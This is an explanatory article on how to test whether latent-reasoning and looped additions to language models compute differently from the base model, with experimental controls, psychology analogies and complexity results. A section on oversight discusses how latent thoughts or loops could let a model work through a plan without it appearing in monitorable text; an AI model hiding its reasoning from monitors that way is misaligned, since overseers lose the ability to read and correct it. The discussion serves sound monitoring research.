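# How to test whether a deliberation component added to a language model computes differently from the base model

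## What a deliberation component is and why higher accuracy does not settle the question

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. By default, it uses about the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, whether that piece completes a cliché or gives the answer to a sum. A deliberation component is anything added to let the model compute longer before it answers. It can be a second network, extra hidden positions, layers that run several times, or reasoning written out in words. The base model is the language model before the component was added.

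Deliberation components often raise test scores. But a higher score can come from more parameters, more training, more room to compute, or repeating what the base model already does. These causes are hard to tell apart, partly because the added stage is usually the base network run again or a copy of it.

### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a small arithmetic problem can show how one works. For the prompt "(9 + 8) × 2 =", the intermediate result is 17 and the answer is 34.

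The model splits the prompt into tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers, called the token's embedding) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2, an old model that much of this research still uses, has 12 layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* guesses that modern frontier models have around 100.

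After each layer, every position in the text has a hidden state, a vector holding what the network has computed there so far. A layer updates this state by using attention to bring in information from earlier positions, then transforming the result with a small feed-forward network. For attention, each layer computes a key and a value at every position. The key determines how much weight later positions give that position, and the value is the information they receive from it. The keys and values of earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. Later positions can access the earlier text only through this cache.

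At the top of the stack, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token it could output next. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write this step as

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W hₜ)

where hₜ is the last hidden state at position t, W is a matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model outputs a token ("34", if all goes well), appends it to the text and runs again for the next one.

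A fast pass is one ordinary run from prompt to answer, with no extra thinking steps. Its limit is serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. In a model with L layers, a fast pass can use at most L layers in sequence, however hard the sum. Suppose a 12-layer model has to add two numbers to get 17 and then double the result. If it reaches 17 by layer 6, six layers remain for the doubling, and the fast pass can do the whole problem. If the addition takes until layer 11, the doubling probably does not fit, and the output will be a guess based on similar sums. Extra positions would allow more computation in parallel but would not lengthen this sequence.

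### Four ways to add deliberation

The coprocessor is the clearest case because it leaves the base model unchanged. *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation* (Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a coprocessor added to a frozen Gemma-2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). Gemma first processes the prompt as usual, which fills the cache. The coprocessor, a second network with the same architecture, takes in that cache and a set of soft tokens, which are trainable vectors that correspond to no word. It outputs between 4 and 64 latent vectors in a single parallel run. The system inserts these after the prompt as if they were further tokens, and the frozen Gemma generates its answer from the prompt and the latent vectors together. The coprocessor starts from Gemma's own weights and trains on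 ordinary text, without being given worked reasoning, only to make the next 16 tokens more probable under the frozen model.

So the coprocessor adds new positions and a second set of weights as large as the first. It also adds a limited amount of serial depth. If each coprocessor layer reads the matching layer of the cache, as the shared architecture suggests, the latent vectors emerge after L coprocessor layers and then pass through L layers of Gemma, for a total depth of about 2L whether there are 4 latent vectors or 64. In the running-sum example, a coprocessor doing new work would put 17 into a latent vector and leave Gemma only the doubling. A coprocessor repeating the fast pass would return the contents of the prompt, or Gemma's first guess, in a form slightly easier for Gemma to use.

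Hao and colleagues' system, Coconut, feeds the hidden vector hₜ back in as the next input vector instead of choosing a token from softmax(W hₜ). It has no second network. A latent thought is a hidden vector of this kind, which arises between prompt and answer and which later computation can use. Each latent thought depends on the one before it, so n of them take n passes, plus a last pass for the answer, and the chain grows to (n + 1)L.

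The training starts from examples with written reasoning and removes that reasoning in stages. At stage k, latent thoughts replace the first k written steps, two thoughts per step for arithmetic word problems, until no written steps remain. The training signal comes only from the remaining text, so it does not specify what a latent thought should contain. On the running sum, the first thoughts would ideally represent 17 and the later ones double it. When Hao and colleagues put the first latent thought through W, as if it were about to become a word, the result often corresponded to an intermediate value of the calculation. If Coconut were repeating the fast pass, every latent thought would decode to the same candidate answers, right or wrong.

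CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) runs the same feedback loop with six latent thoughts but trains it differently. One model is trained on two tasks together, using written reasoning as the teacher and only latent thoughts as the student. Training pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", across all layers. A small two-layer network transforms each thought before it re-enters the model, so CODI adds a few weights. In one case that Shen and colleagues decoded, the thoughts gave 20, 7 and 27 before the model answered 9, with vectors that decoded to nothing meaningful in between. This does not yet establish that the answer depended on the 27.

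A looped model applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Huginn, from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has three parts: a prelude P of two layers, a core R of four layers that loops, and a coda C of two layers. With x for the prompt and r for the number of loops:

e = P(x)
s₀ = random noise
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r
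output = C(s_r)

The core receives the processed prompt e again at every loop. With 32 loops, the eight real layers unfold into a chain of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), loops its whole stack of 24 or 48 layers up to four times, and the prompt enters only once. An exit gate, a small trained output, gives a probability of stopping after each loop. Looping here adds only serial steps, with no new weights or positions in the text.

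Zhu and colleagues point out that people describe the same looped architecture in two ways: as a deep transformer whose layers share weights, which saves memory, or as a chain of silent thoughts that refines an answer. In the running sum, the second description fits if an early loop computes 17 and a later loop turns it into 34. The loops are repeating if 34 and the competing answers are all present after the first loop and later loops only adjust their relative probabilities.

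For some looped models, it is also unclear what counts as the base model. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) distinguishes native looped models such as Ouro, which loop throughout their training, from retrofitted ones, which start as ordinary models. A retrofitted model can be compared with the model it started from. For Ouro, the nearest substitute is its own first loop, which has the form of an ordinary transformer and whose output was trained directly. Huginn was trained with 32 loops on average, so running it for one loop gives a poor substitute.

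Written chain of thought is the most familiar of the four. The model writes "9 + 8 = 17, and 17 × 2 = 34", and each token it writes becomes input, so the second step can start from 17. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), describes both this and the hidden methods as generating a trace, then an answer that depends on the prompt and the trace. Reasoning is explicit when the trace is text and implicit when it stays inside the model. A prompt alone can elicit written reasoning, so it needs no new weights, though current reasoning models get further training for it. Repetition here would mean that the model had already computed 34 by the end of the prompt, before writing any steps, and the transcript could be identical whether or not that had happened.

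| Design | New weights | New positions | Longest chain of layers | What it reuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coprocessor | A second full network | 4 to 64 latent vectors | About 2L | The frozen base model and its cache |
| Coconut | None added, existing ones retrained | n latent thoughts | (n + 1)L | The same network at every step |
| CODI | A small two-layer network, plus retraining | 6 latent thoughts | About 7L | The same network at every step |
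| Huginn | None per loop | None | 2 + 4r + 2 | Four core layers and the processed prompt |
| Ouro | None per loop, apart from the exit gate | None | Up to 4L | The whole stack |
| Written reasoning | None with plain prompting | n written tokens | Up to (n + 1)L | The whole model and its cache |

### Why a better score leaves the question open

All four kinds of addition can raise accuracy. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths word problems, Liu and colleagues raised Gemma's accuracy from 21.4% to 31.4% with 64 latent vectors. Coconut raised GPT-2's accuracy from 16.5% to 34.1%, and CODI raised it from 19.1% to 43.7%, close to the 44.1% that Shen and colleagues got from written reasoning.

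Hao and colleagues tested variants of Coconut that help separate the sources of its 17.6-point gain. GPT-2 reached 21.6% with the staged training but no latent thoughts. It reached 24.1% when the thoughts were replaced with pause tokens, which give the model room to compute but feed no hidden state back. So 7.6 points of the gain came without hidden-state feedback. The other ten seem to come from the feedback, but these results do not show whether it carried the calculation forward or gave the model more attempts at the same guess.

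When Shen and colleagues removed the term that pulls student towards teacher from CODI's training loss, accuracy fell to 24.5%, although the six latent thoughts and the longer chain of layers were still in place. Extra serial depth allows more computation, but training determines how much of that depth a model uses. The coprocessor added a second network and roughly 200 billion tokens of training that the frozen Gemma never had. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, rebuilt the design on smaller models. They found that a single model with soft embeddings (trained input vectors that give it extra positions) nearly matched their best two-network system, and concluded that current versions mostly add compute.

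Grading also exaggerates small changes in probability. Suppose the fast pass gives 36 a probability of 0.31 and 34 a probability of 0.30. A grader that takes the most likely token marks the answer wrong. If a second look at the same information raises 34 to 0.32, the answer is marked right, even if no stage computed the intermediate value 17. Over a thousand problems, changes this small can add several points of accuracy. Conversely, if the base model already outputs 34 because the problem was in its training data, a component that properly adds and then doubles does not raise the score.

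Finding 17 in the component is also not enough, because the base model may already have had 17 in its middle layers. The component does new work if it reaches a result that the fast pass did not reach in time to use, and if the answer depends on that result. In that case, changing the 17 to 15 inside the component should change the output to 30.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for part of this pattern in Huginn, using sums of this form. When told to answer immediately, Huginn got only 19% of the 2,000 sums right. They then took 67 sums it had answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1, and tracked two tokens from loop to loop: the intermediate result (6) and the final one (7). If Huginn worked in steps, the 6 should become prominent before the 7. Both rose quickly in the early loops, with the final answer generally ahead. On GSM8K without written steps, accuracy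 rose from 3.1% at 4 loops to 4.9% at 32, and was no better at 256. When Huginn could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% under strict marking. Lu and colleagues caution that their tools may have missed subtler latent reasoning, and the results come from one model with 3.5 billion parameters.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight looped models. In six of them, the top choice after the first iteration was already the final one for 76 to 89% of generated tokens. The later iterations therefore look largely repetitive, but many tokens in any answer are easy, and the average could hide a few on which the loops matter. Huginn was one of the two exceptions. Its top choices settled gradually even though the 6-then-7 pattern was missing, so gradual settling does not seem to imply a sequence of steps.

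### What depends on the answer

The question matters partly because deliberation components use extra time and memory, which cost money. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each loop requires a full pass through the shared block and, in standard implementations, stores its own keys and values, so delay and memory both grow with the number of loops. Adding a coprocessor roughly doubles the weights. Latent thoughts take less time than written reasoning but more than a direct answer. Shen and colleagues measured 0.062 seconds per problem for CODI on GPT-2, compared with 0.17 for written reasoning and 0.035 for a direct answer. If the extra stage mostly repeats the fast pass, a larger model or more ordinary training may well reach the same accuracy at a lower cost.

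The other part is oversight. If a model reasons only in writing, any chain of computation longer than L layers has to pass through written tokens, which a person or a monitoring program can read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, consider reading these tokens an imperfect but promising way to catch an intent to misbehave, and they warn that developers' design decisions may eliminate it. With latent thoughts or loops, a long chain can run entirely through vectors instead.

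The worry now extends beyond small research models. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch story, calls the technique "recurrent depth", the term Geiping and colleagues use for looping. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". How bad it is depends a good deal on what the loops do. Loops that only strengthen a choice made on the first pass hide little that a monitor would want to read. But if the loops compute 17 as an intermediate step towards 34, they could also work through the steps of a plan without any of them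 appearing in the text.

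## Stating what "different computation" means so that a test can fail

"The component computes differently" is too vague to test, because nearly any result fits it. A second network has its own weights, so its arithmetic differs from the base model's in some trivial sense even if it contributes nothing. A test can fail only if someone says beforehand which observation would refute the claim. People use the phrase for at least four claims, which need increasingly strong evidence:

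1. The answer depends on the component. This is false if the answers stay the same when a tester removes the component's output or swaps in its output from another problem.
2. The component helps more than the same resources spent without it. This is false if a matched baseline, which has the same data, parameters, positions or compute but lacks the mechanism, scores just as well.
3. The component's successive steps do non-redundant work. This is false if the system does just as well when it stops after the first step, or when copies of the first step replace the later ones.
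4. The component runs an identifiable procedure that the fast pass does not run. The tester has to name the procedure first, for instance "add 9 and 8, store 17, then double it". The claim is false if changing the stored 17 to 15 fails to move the answer to 30, or if the fast pass already stores and uses 17 in the same way.

The claims are ordered by how much evidence each needs, but a later claim does not strictly imply the earlier ones. For instance, if the matched baseline has memorised the sums, the fourth claim can hold while the second fails. The second claim matters most for deciding whether the component is worth adding, while the third and fourth matter for detecting hidden reasoning, which a good baseline score does not rule out.

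### How one claim can hold while the next fails

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI alongside several controls, including pause-as-thought, the pause-token variant of Coconut. Removing Coconut's latent thoughts at test time cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, so its answers clearly depended on them. But that 28-point drop is larger than what the thoughts add, because the model had adapted to having them during training. The pause-as-thought model scored 26.4%, about nine points below Coconut. That gap is the evidence for the second claim, and it is close to the ten points that Hao and colleagues found.

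A model can depend on a component that lowers its accuracy. In another control, Aswal and colleagues randomly mixed examples from other training stages into Coconut's curriculum. Removing the resulting model's latent thoughts raised its GSM8K accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%. The first claim therefore holds but the second fails, because the same weights did better with less computation.

*Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) has a milder case from chemistry. On a description task, swapping the latent thoughts changed a quarter of the outputs but barely changed the score (0.573 to 0.570). A learned soft prompt, which has no latent reasoning, scored 0.577. On a reaction task, 99% of the outputs stayed identical after the swap, which is already evidence against the first claim. Each configuration was trained only once, so small differences between separately trained models mean little.

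A model can also score well when the first claim fails. On a graph task, where the model follows links between made-up categories, Coconut scored 98.0% and a model trained on written reasoning scored 79.0%. When Aswal and colleagues removed Coconut's latent thoughts, its accuracy fell only to 97.8%, so the 19-point gap does not show that the model depends on them. Other interventions suggested that the thoughts still had some weak influence, so dependence seems to be a matter of degree.

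The second claim can hold while the third fails. Suppose a component produces six latent thoughts, of which the first computes 17 and the other five are copies of it. The component could easily beat a baseline with six meaningless tokens, yet cutting it to one thought would not hurt performance. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar but less tidy result. Once the right answer had formed, later latent steps recovered it on some problems and overturned it on others, with little net gain. A tester would miss these changes by looking only at average accuracy, and would mistake them for progress by counting only changed answers.

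For CODI on GSM8K, the earlier claims look fairly well supported, but the fourth does not. Removing CODI's thoughts cut accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6%. The thoughts also changed from step to step, whereas on the graph task each was close to a copy of the one before. That change is only suggestive, since a vector can change without doing useful work. The proposed procedure is a scratchpad, where successive thoughts hold the intermediate results in order. But Aswal and colleagues decoded intermediate results more often from the pause-as-thought model, which has no feedback, than from CODI. In every model, the match between the order of the thoughts and the order of the written steps fell sharply at later steps. CODI may well run some procedure, but these decoding results are poor evidence that it is a scratchpad.

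### Rival explanations and their controls

Most of the rival explanations for a higher score threaten the second claim.

| Rival explanation | How it could raise the score | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | The component's training includes text or problems that the base model never had | Train the base model further on the same material, for the same number of steps |
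| More parameters | New weights store more facts and patterns | Give the base model as many new trainable weights, without the extra stage |
| More positions | The model has more room to compute in parallel | Fill the same number of positions with pause tokens or soft embeddings |
| More applications of the same layers | Extra passes improve a guess, whatever the mechanism | Spend the same number of passes on repeated attempts or a search, without the component |
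| Recalibrated confidence | Probability shifts between answers that the fast pass already favoured | Train a small re-ranker on the fast pass's candidate answers and their probabilities |
| Training curriculum | The order of training improves the weights, whether or not the component does anything | Keep the curriculum and remove the mechanism, then keep the mechanism and change the curriculum |
| Shortcuts | A surface cue happens to go with the right answer | Test on problems where the cue and the intended reasoning give different answers |

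A fair baseline needs as many rounds of training as the deliberation model, as well as the same data. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which argues that weights matter more than the latent scratchpad in a chess model, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 12,002 positions, then trained the latent version from that checkpoint on the same positions. The latent version therefore saw no new positions, but it had more rounds of training on the old ones than the fine-tuned model did.

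A tester cannot correct for extra training data by subtracting a few points, because more data does not always help. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that starting from a checkpoint with extra large-scale pretraining hurt their two-network system on GSM8K and the graph task, but helped on Countdown, a number puzzle on which they trained the system without a staged curriculum. A mismatch in training can therefore make a component look better or worse than it is.

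The row on repeated layers does not quite apply to a looped model. Applying the same layers more often is the mechanism itself, so no control can remove it and still leave a looped model. The test of the second claim therefore has to compare the looped model with an ordinary one of equal compute. The test of the third claim checks whether the later loops merely repeat the first.

Recalibration that makes the model more or less confident across all answers without changing their order leaves the top answer, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. To change the top answer, a component has to move probability from one candidate answer to another, for example from 36 to 34. The re-ranker tests whether the fast pass's probabilities contain enough information to do this. It should not have access to the model's hidden states, because it could use them to do new computation and become a small deliberation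 component.

The curriculum needs two controls because it can produce patterns that people take for reasoning. Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's latent thoughts on the graph task as a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the pause-as-thought model, which has no hidden-state feedback. When they kept the feedback but disturbed the curriculum, the pattern reversed, so it appears to depend more on the curriculum than on the feedback.

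A training curriculum can also weaken the link between reasoning and answer. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tracked a faithfulness measure called CFR through Coconut-style training. CFR fell as latent thoughts replaced the written steps, and delaying one of these replacements by six epochs (passes through the training data) also delayed the fall. The standard run ended with an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.76 for written reasoning, but its CFR was only 0.10.

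Running these controls one at a time still lets researchers reinterpret the results afterwards. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) sets three conditions for an experiment that could settle such a dispute. The experiment must vary written reasoning, latent states and the amount of serial computation separately. It must include a matched control for every targeted change, such as a sham intervention on the latent state. The experimenter must also say in advance which pattern of results would favour which explanation. Otherwise, researchers can attribute any gain to more compute after seeing the results.

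Wang's own comparison used three models and tried to equalise compute. On a corrected version of GSM8K, latent methods scored 1.9 points higher than the next best family. On harder mathematics problems, methods that used extra compute for sampling or search led by 3.4 points. So whether the second claim holds probably depends on the task. I would not rely on the exact margins, which are small and depend on how the compute formula weighs a decoding step against, say, a call to a verifier.

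### Different answers and different procedures

The fourth claim depends on the distinction between functions and procedures. A function pairs each input with an output, and a procedure is a way of computing the output from the input. For (9 + 8) × 2, a system can add first and then double 17, or it can double each number and then add 18 and 16. Both procedures give the right answer for every pair of numbers, so the answers alone cannot show which one a system uses, no matter how many questions are tested.

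Different answers do not establish a different procedure either. If a component raises accuracy, some answers have changed, so the whole system computes a different function. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes the function, and so does a slight shift of preference from 36 to 34. Running the same procedure for longer, or with smaller rounding errors, would change it too.

Behaviour is more useful for ruling procedures out. Suppose the second number is 8 in every training problem. A system could then double the first number and add 16, which gives 34 for (9 + 8) × 2 without computing 17. On (9 + 7) × 2, this shortcut still gives 34, but the correct answer is 32.

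*Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) describes the same strategy in research on people. When people judge only whether a conclusion is believable, they still favour logically valid arguments, which looks like an intuitive grasp of logic. But in valid arguments the wording of the conclusion usually matches the premises. So the researchers also used arguments whose conclusion matches the wording of the premises but does not follow from them, such as "If the tumour disappears then the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; so the tumour disappeared". In earlier experiments, people's ratings had followed the matching even when the argument was invalid.

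A result like that is evidence against one procedure, but it doesn't identify the one in use, because many others would produce the same answers. Evidence for a particular procedure has to come from inside the system, as in the test that changes 17 to 15. Aswal and colleagues warn that even then, more than one explanation can fit the result of an intervention.

### Two criteria from psychology

Psychologists similarly dispute whether fast and slow human thinking need two mechanisms. Evans and Stanovich (2013) hold that rapid, autonomous processes supply a default answer unless a second type of process intervenes, one that supports hypothetical thinking and relies heavily on working memory. De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises the common assumption that some answers are beyond the fast system. Dewey, in *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, recasts the dispute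 as whether the processes before and after a person commits extra mental resources run two interestingly different types of algorithm. Dewey puts the burden of proof on those who posit two types, and doubts that behavioural methods will be enough to settle the question.

The designer of a deliberation component has already chosen the point at which extra resources come in, but Dewey's question remains of whether the algorithms on either side of that point differ in an interesting way. Any two sets of weights run different algorithms if we describe them in enough detail, and all transformers run the same algorithm if we describe them coarsely enough. The fourth claim therefore has to specify its intermediate values and their order.

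One criterion psychologists use is formal model comparison. In *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) used data from people who answered each problem twice, first under a strict time limit and then without one. Their models treat a decision as a race, in which evidence for the logical answer and evidence for the tempting error build up until one reaches a threshold. The default model uses the same parameters for the first and second answers. Five others let parameters such as the rate of accumulation change between the two, in some cases depending on the person's confidence in the first answer.

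Purcell and colleagues scored the models with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The default model had the best average score and fit about 70% of individuals best. The researchers call the results preliminary.

For a language model, the equivalent would be to predict the component's answers from the fast pass's probabilities, using one simple rule for all problems. A rival model could add a term for the number of reasoning steps each problem needs. If that term does not improve the predictions enough to justify the added complexity, the behaviour gives no reason to posit a second procedure. But the criterion only ranks the models included in the comparison. *Computational Models of Dual-Process Reasoning*, which describes a fuller version of the work, reports that all six models reproduced the core patterns in the human data. Shared parameters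 also do not imply a shared procedure in a neural network. Coconut applies the same weights at every step, but it could still add at one step and double at the next.

State-trace analysis makes weaker assumptions. It tests whether a single underlying quantity could account for performance in both modes, provided that more of it never lowers the score in either. Suppose the base model scores 20%, 60% and 90% on three-step, two-step and one-step problems, and adding a component raises these scores to 55%, 85% and 95%. A single quantity, such as how easy each type is for the model, can explain both sets of scores because the three types keep the same order. The larger gains on longer problems therefore don't show that the component has a special mechanism for them. The gain on one-step problems is small partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If the three-step score had instead risen to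 90%, above the two-step score, a single quantity could not explain both sets.

Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied this test to experiments that Evans and Stanovich had cited as evidence for two types of reasoning. Many of the original papers did not report how much scores varied between people, so Stephens and colleagues tried several values for this spread. With the smallest plausible value, six of 16 tests required a second dimension, and with larger values none did. A tester can largely avoid this difficulty with language models by running thousands of problems and measuring the spread directly.

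The result is still weak evidence about mechanism, whether it shows one dimension or two. Finding one dimension does not prove that there is only one procedure, because two procedures could improve together across all the problem types tested. A second dimension might reflect a change in how readily the system gives a particular answer. It might also reflect training, since a component trained mostly on arithmetic could reorder the problem types simply by improving at arithmetic. Comparing the component with a baseline that had the same training, instead of with the original base model, controls for this effect of training.

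Two modes can also give different judgements from the same evidence. *Are there two processes in reasoning?* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2018) compared models of how people judge arguments under inductive and deductive instructions. The only testable model that fitted all three data sets had one dimension of argument strength and a separate threshold for each kind of judgement. A deliberation component could likewise change many yes-or-no answers just by moving the threshold for "yes".

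## Choosing tasks that repeating the fast pass cannot solve

If the fast pass can already solve a problem, a deliberation component can get the right answer by repeating that pass. To test whether the component carries a calculation forward, a tester needs problems that the fast pass fails because it runs out of steps, not because it lacks a fact or misreads the question. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time, memory or parallel work they need, helps the tester guess which problems those are. The tester then has to check the guess on the actual model.

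### How layers limit the number of steps

Theorists study the serial depth of a fast pass by treating the pass as a circuit of simple gates, whose depth is the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using gates that compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes over any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ). A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided it stores numbers with about log n bits of precision. TC⁰ includes some problems that take a person many steps. For example, a circuit of small fixed depth can add up a long list of numbers, because majority gates can count.

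*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists three problems that one pass probably cannot solve in general: simulating any finite automaton (a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input), deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one point to another, and solving linear equations. The limit is not certain because it depends on standard but unproven conjectures that TC⁰ is smaller than certain other complexity classes.

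### What each kind of addition changes

Which problems a model can solve with written reasoning depends on how many tokens it may write. The table gives Merrill and Sabharwal's results for written reasoning and their later results for padding and loops. Padding means adding blank tokens to the input, as with filler tokens. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

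| Addition | Amount, for input length n | What the model can solve with suitable weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Padding | Polynomial in n | Exactly TC⁰ |
| Written reasoning | About log n tokens | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Written reasoning | About n tokens | Any finite automaton, among other things |
| Written reasoning | Polynomial in n | Exactly P |
| Loops | About log n | Any finite automaton |
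| Loops and padding | About log n loops, n³ blank tokens | Whether a path connects two of n points |
| Loops and padding | (log n)ᵈ loops, polynomial padding | Exactly TCᵈ, whose circuits have depth (log n)ᵈ |

The result on padding comes from *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), in which each blank token stands for one way of filling in the variables of a logical formula, and the network checks all of these cases at once. Blank tokens therefore add parallel computation but no serial steps. They can still improve accuracy on problems that split into many independent checks, so better accuracy with more positions does not imply that the model computed more steps in series.

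Looping lengthens the computation. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how a looped model can find paths in a graph. Write B_ℓ(i, j) for "there is a path of at most 2^ℓ links from i to j". The network starts from the links in the prompt and applies one rule in every loop:

B_ℓ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some k, both B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are true.

Each loop uses two layers and doubles the length of the paths covered, so about log₂ n loops are enough for n points. The n³ blank tokens hold the combinations of i, k and j. If the number of layers were fixed, the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial to get the same power.

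Feeding hidden states back, as Coconut does, has a similar effect. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, describe a problem as a graph of intermediate results. Written reasoning can solve it in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size, while for looping or latent thoughts the number is proportional to the graph's longest path. For (9 + 8) × (6 + 5), written reasoning would produce 17, 11 and 187 in three steps, while a latent method could compute 17 and 11 together and finish in two. One advantage of written reasoning is that it can sample tokens at random, which helps with approximate counting.

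All the positive results assume somewhat idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each attention head attends only to its highest-scoring positions, and that each layer can select part of the hidden state before normalising it. Their path-finding construction also uses some heads that attend to later positions, which an ordinary language model could imitate only with more padding. Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input length, with hidden vectors that grow with the problem. The choice of idealisation may not matter much for padding. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the results hold for several types of attention and model width, although constant precision shrinks the class of solvable problems to AC⁰, whose circuits lack majority gates.

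### What the theorems leave open

These positive results use hand-designed weights, so they show only what a component could do. Training may never produce such weights, or may produce a component that relies on a surface cue because the cue works well enough. The negative results hold for every possible setting of the weights, but only as inputs grow without limit.

The negative results also apply to most deliberation components. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any procedure that runs a fixed transformer a constant number of times is still a circuit of fixed depth. By that reasoning, the coprocessor, CODI with its six latent thoughts and Ouro with its four loops all remain within TC⁰. On long enough inputs, they must fail at the same tasks the base model fails at in theory. Any advantage they have must appear at moderate lengths, where a chain of 84 layers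 is enough and one of 12 is not.

A fast pass can do a lot at moderate input lengths. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, 32 layers are enough to find paths among 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for about two billion points.

They also tested whether training finds such efficient solutions. In the task, known as the A₅ word problem, the model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from the 60 even ones, and must give their combined effect after each item. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest list that the best run of each size handled with at least 95% accuracy. Each doubling of that length took only about 4.8 more layers. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven items. So ordinary training can find a solution whose depth grows far more slowly than the number of steps.

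### An exercise with eight items

A tester could list a random permutation of eight items as eight links, name a starting item, and ask which item comes after following k links. If k = 8 and the base model has, say, six layers, there are more steps than layers, and each step seems to need the result of the previous one. A random guess is right one time in eight.

The model does not have to follow the links one at a time, though. It can combine them in pairs, much as in the path-finding construction. Take the cycle 1 → 5 → 2 → 7 → 4 → 8 → 3 → 6 → 1:

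| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 link | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After 2 links | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| After 4 links | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The network gets each new row by applying the previous row to itself, for all eight items at once. This doubles the number of hops each round, so eight hops take three rounds and 64 would take six. If a round takes two layers, a 12-layer model can follow 64 hops, or fewer if it needs some layers for setup. Having more hops than layers therefore rules out only a model that follows one link per layer.

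A fourth row would show another fault. After eight links, every item is back where it started, which happens whenever the eight items form a single cycle. In a random permutation, the starting item is equally likely to be on a cycle of any length from 1 to 8, and eight links lead back to it if that length is 1, 2, 4 or 8. Always answering with the starting item is therefore right half the time after eight links, and a quarter of the time after seven. The baseline has to be the accuracy of the best guess that ignores the links, which here is much higher than one in eight.

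In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) study looped models on a version of this task, using only permutations that form a single cycle. This ensures that the starting item is never the answer when there are fewer hops than items. But on a cycle of N items, H hops forward lead to the same place as N − H hops backward, so no question needs more than N/2 steps in sequence. With eight items, the hardest case is four hops. They therefore added a version with 32 items and up to 15 hops, where walking backward is never shorter.

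The tester could also draw a fresh random permutation for every hop. All eight answers are then equally likely, so chance accuracy is exactly one in eight, and there is no shorter route to the answer. But the prompt gets longer, and the model can still combine the permutations in pairs.

### Tasks that may lack a parallel route

Links combine easily because two in a row make another link, which still takes one item to one item. But combining rules with two inputs can produce a rule with more inputs. Suppose the prompt defines a chain of logic gates, such as "g7 is true if g2 is true and g5 is false", and asks for the value of the last one. Combining two layers of gates gives a rule with up to four inputs, and each further layer doubles that maximum, so tables of combined rules soon become too large to store.

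Evaluating such circuits and working out what follows from rules of the form "if a and b, then c" are among the hardest problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even (log n)ᵈ loops should not be enough for these problems unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution. Most theorists doubt that every problem does, but no one has disproved it either.

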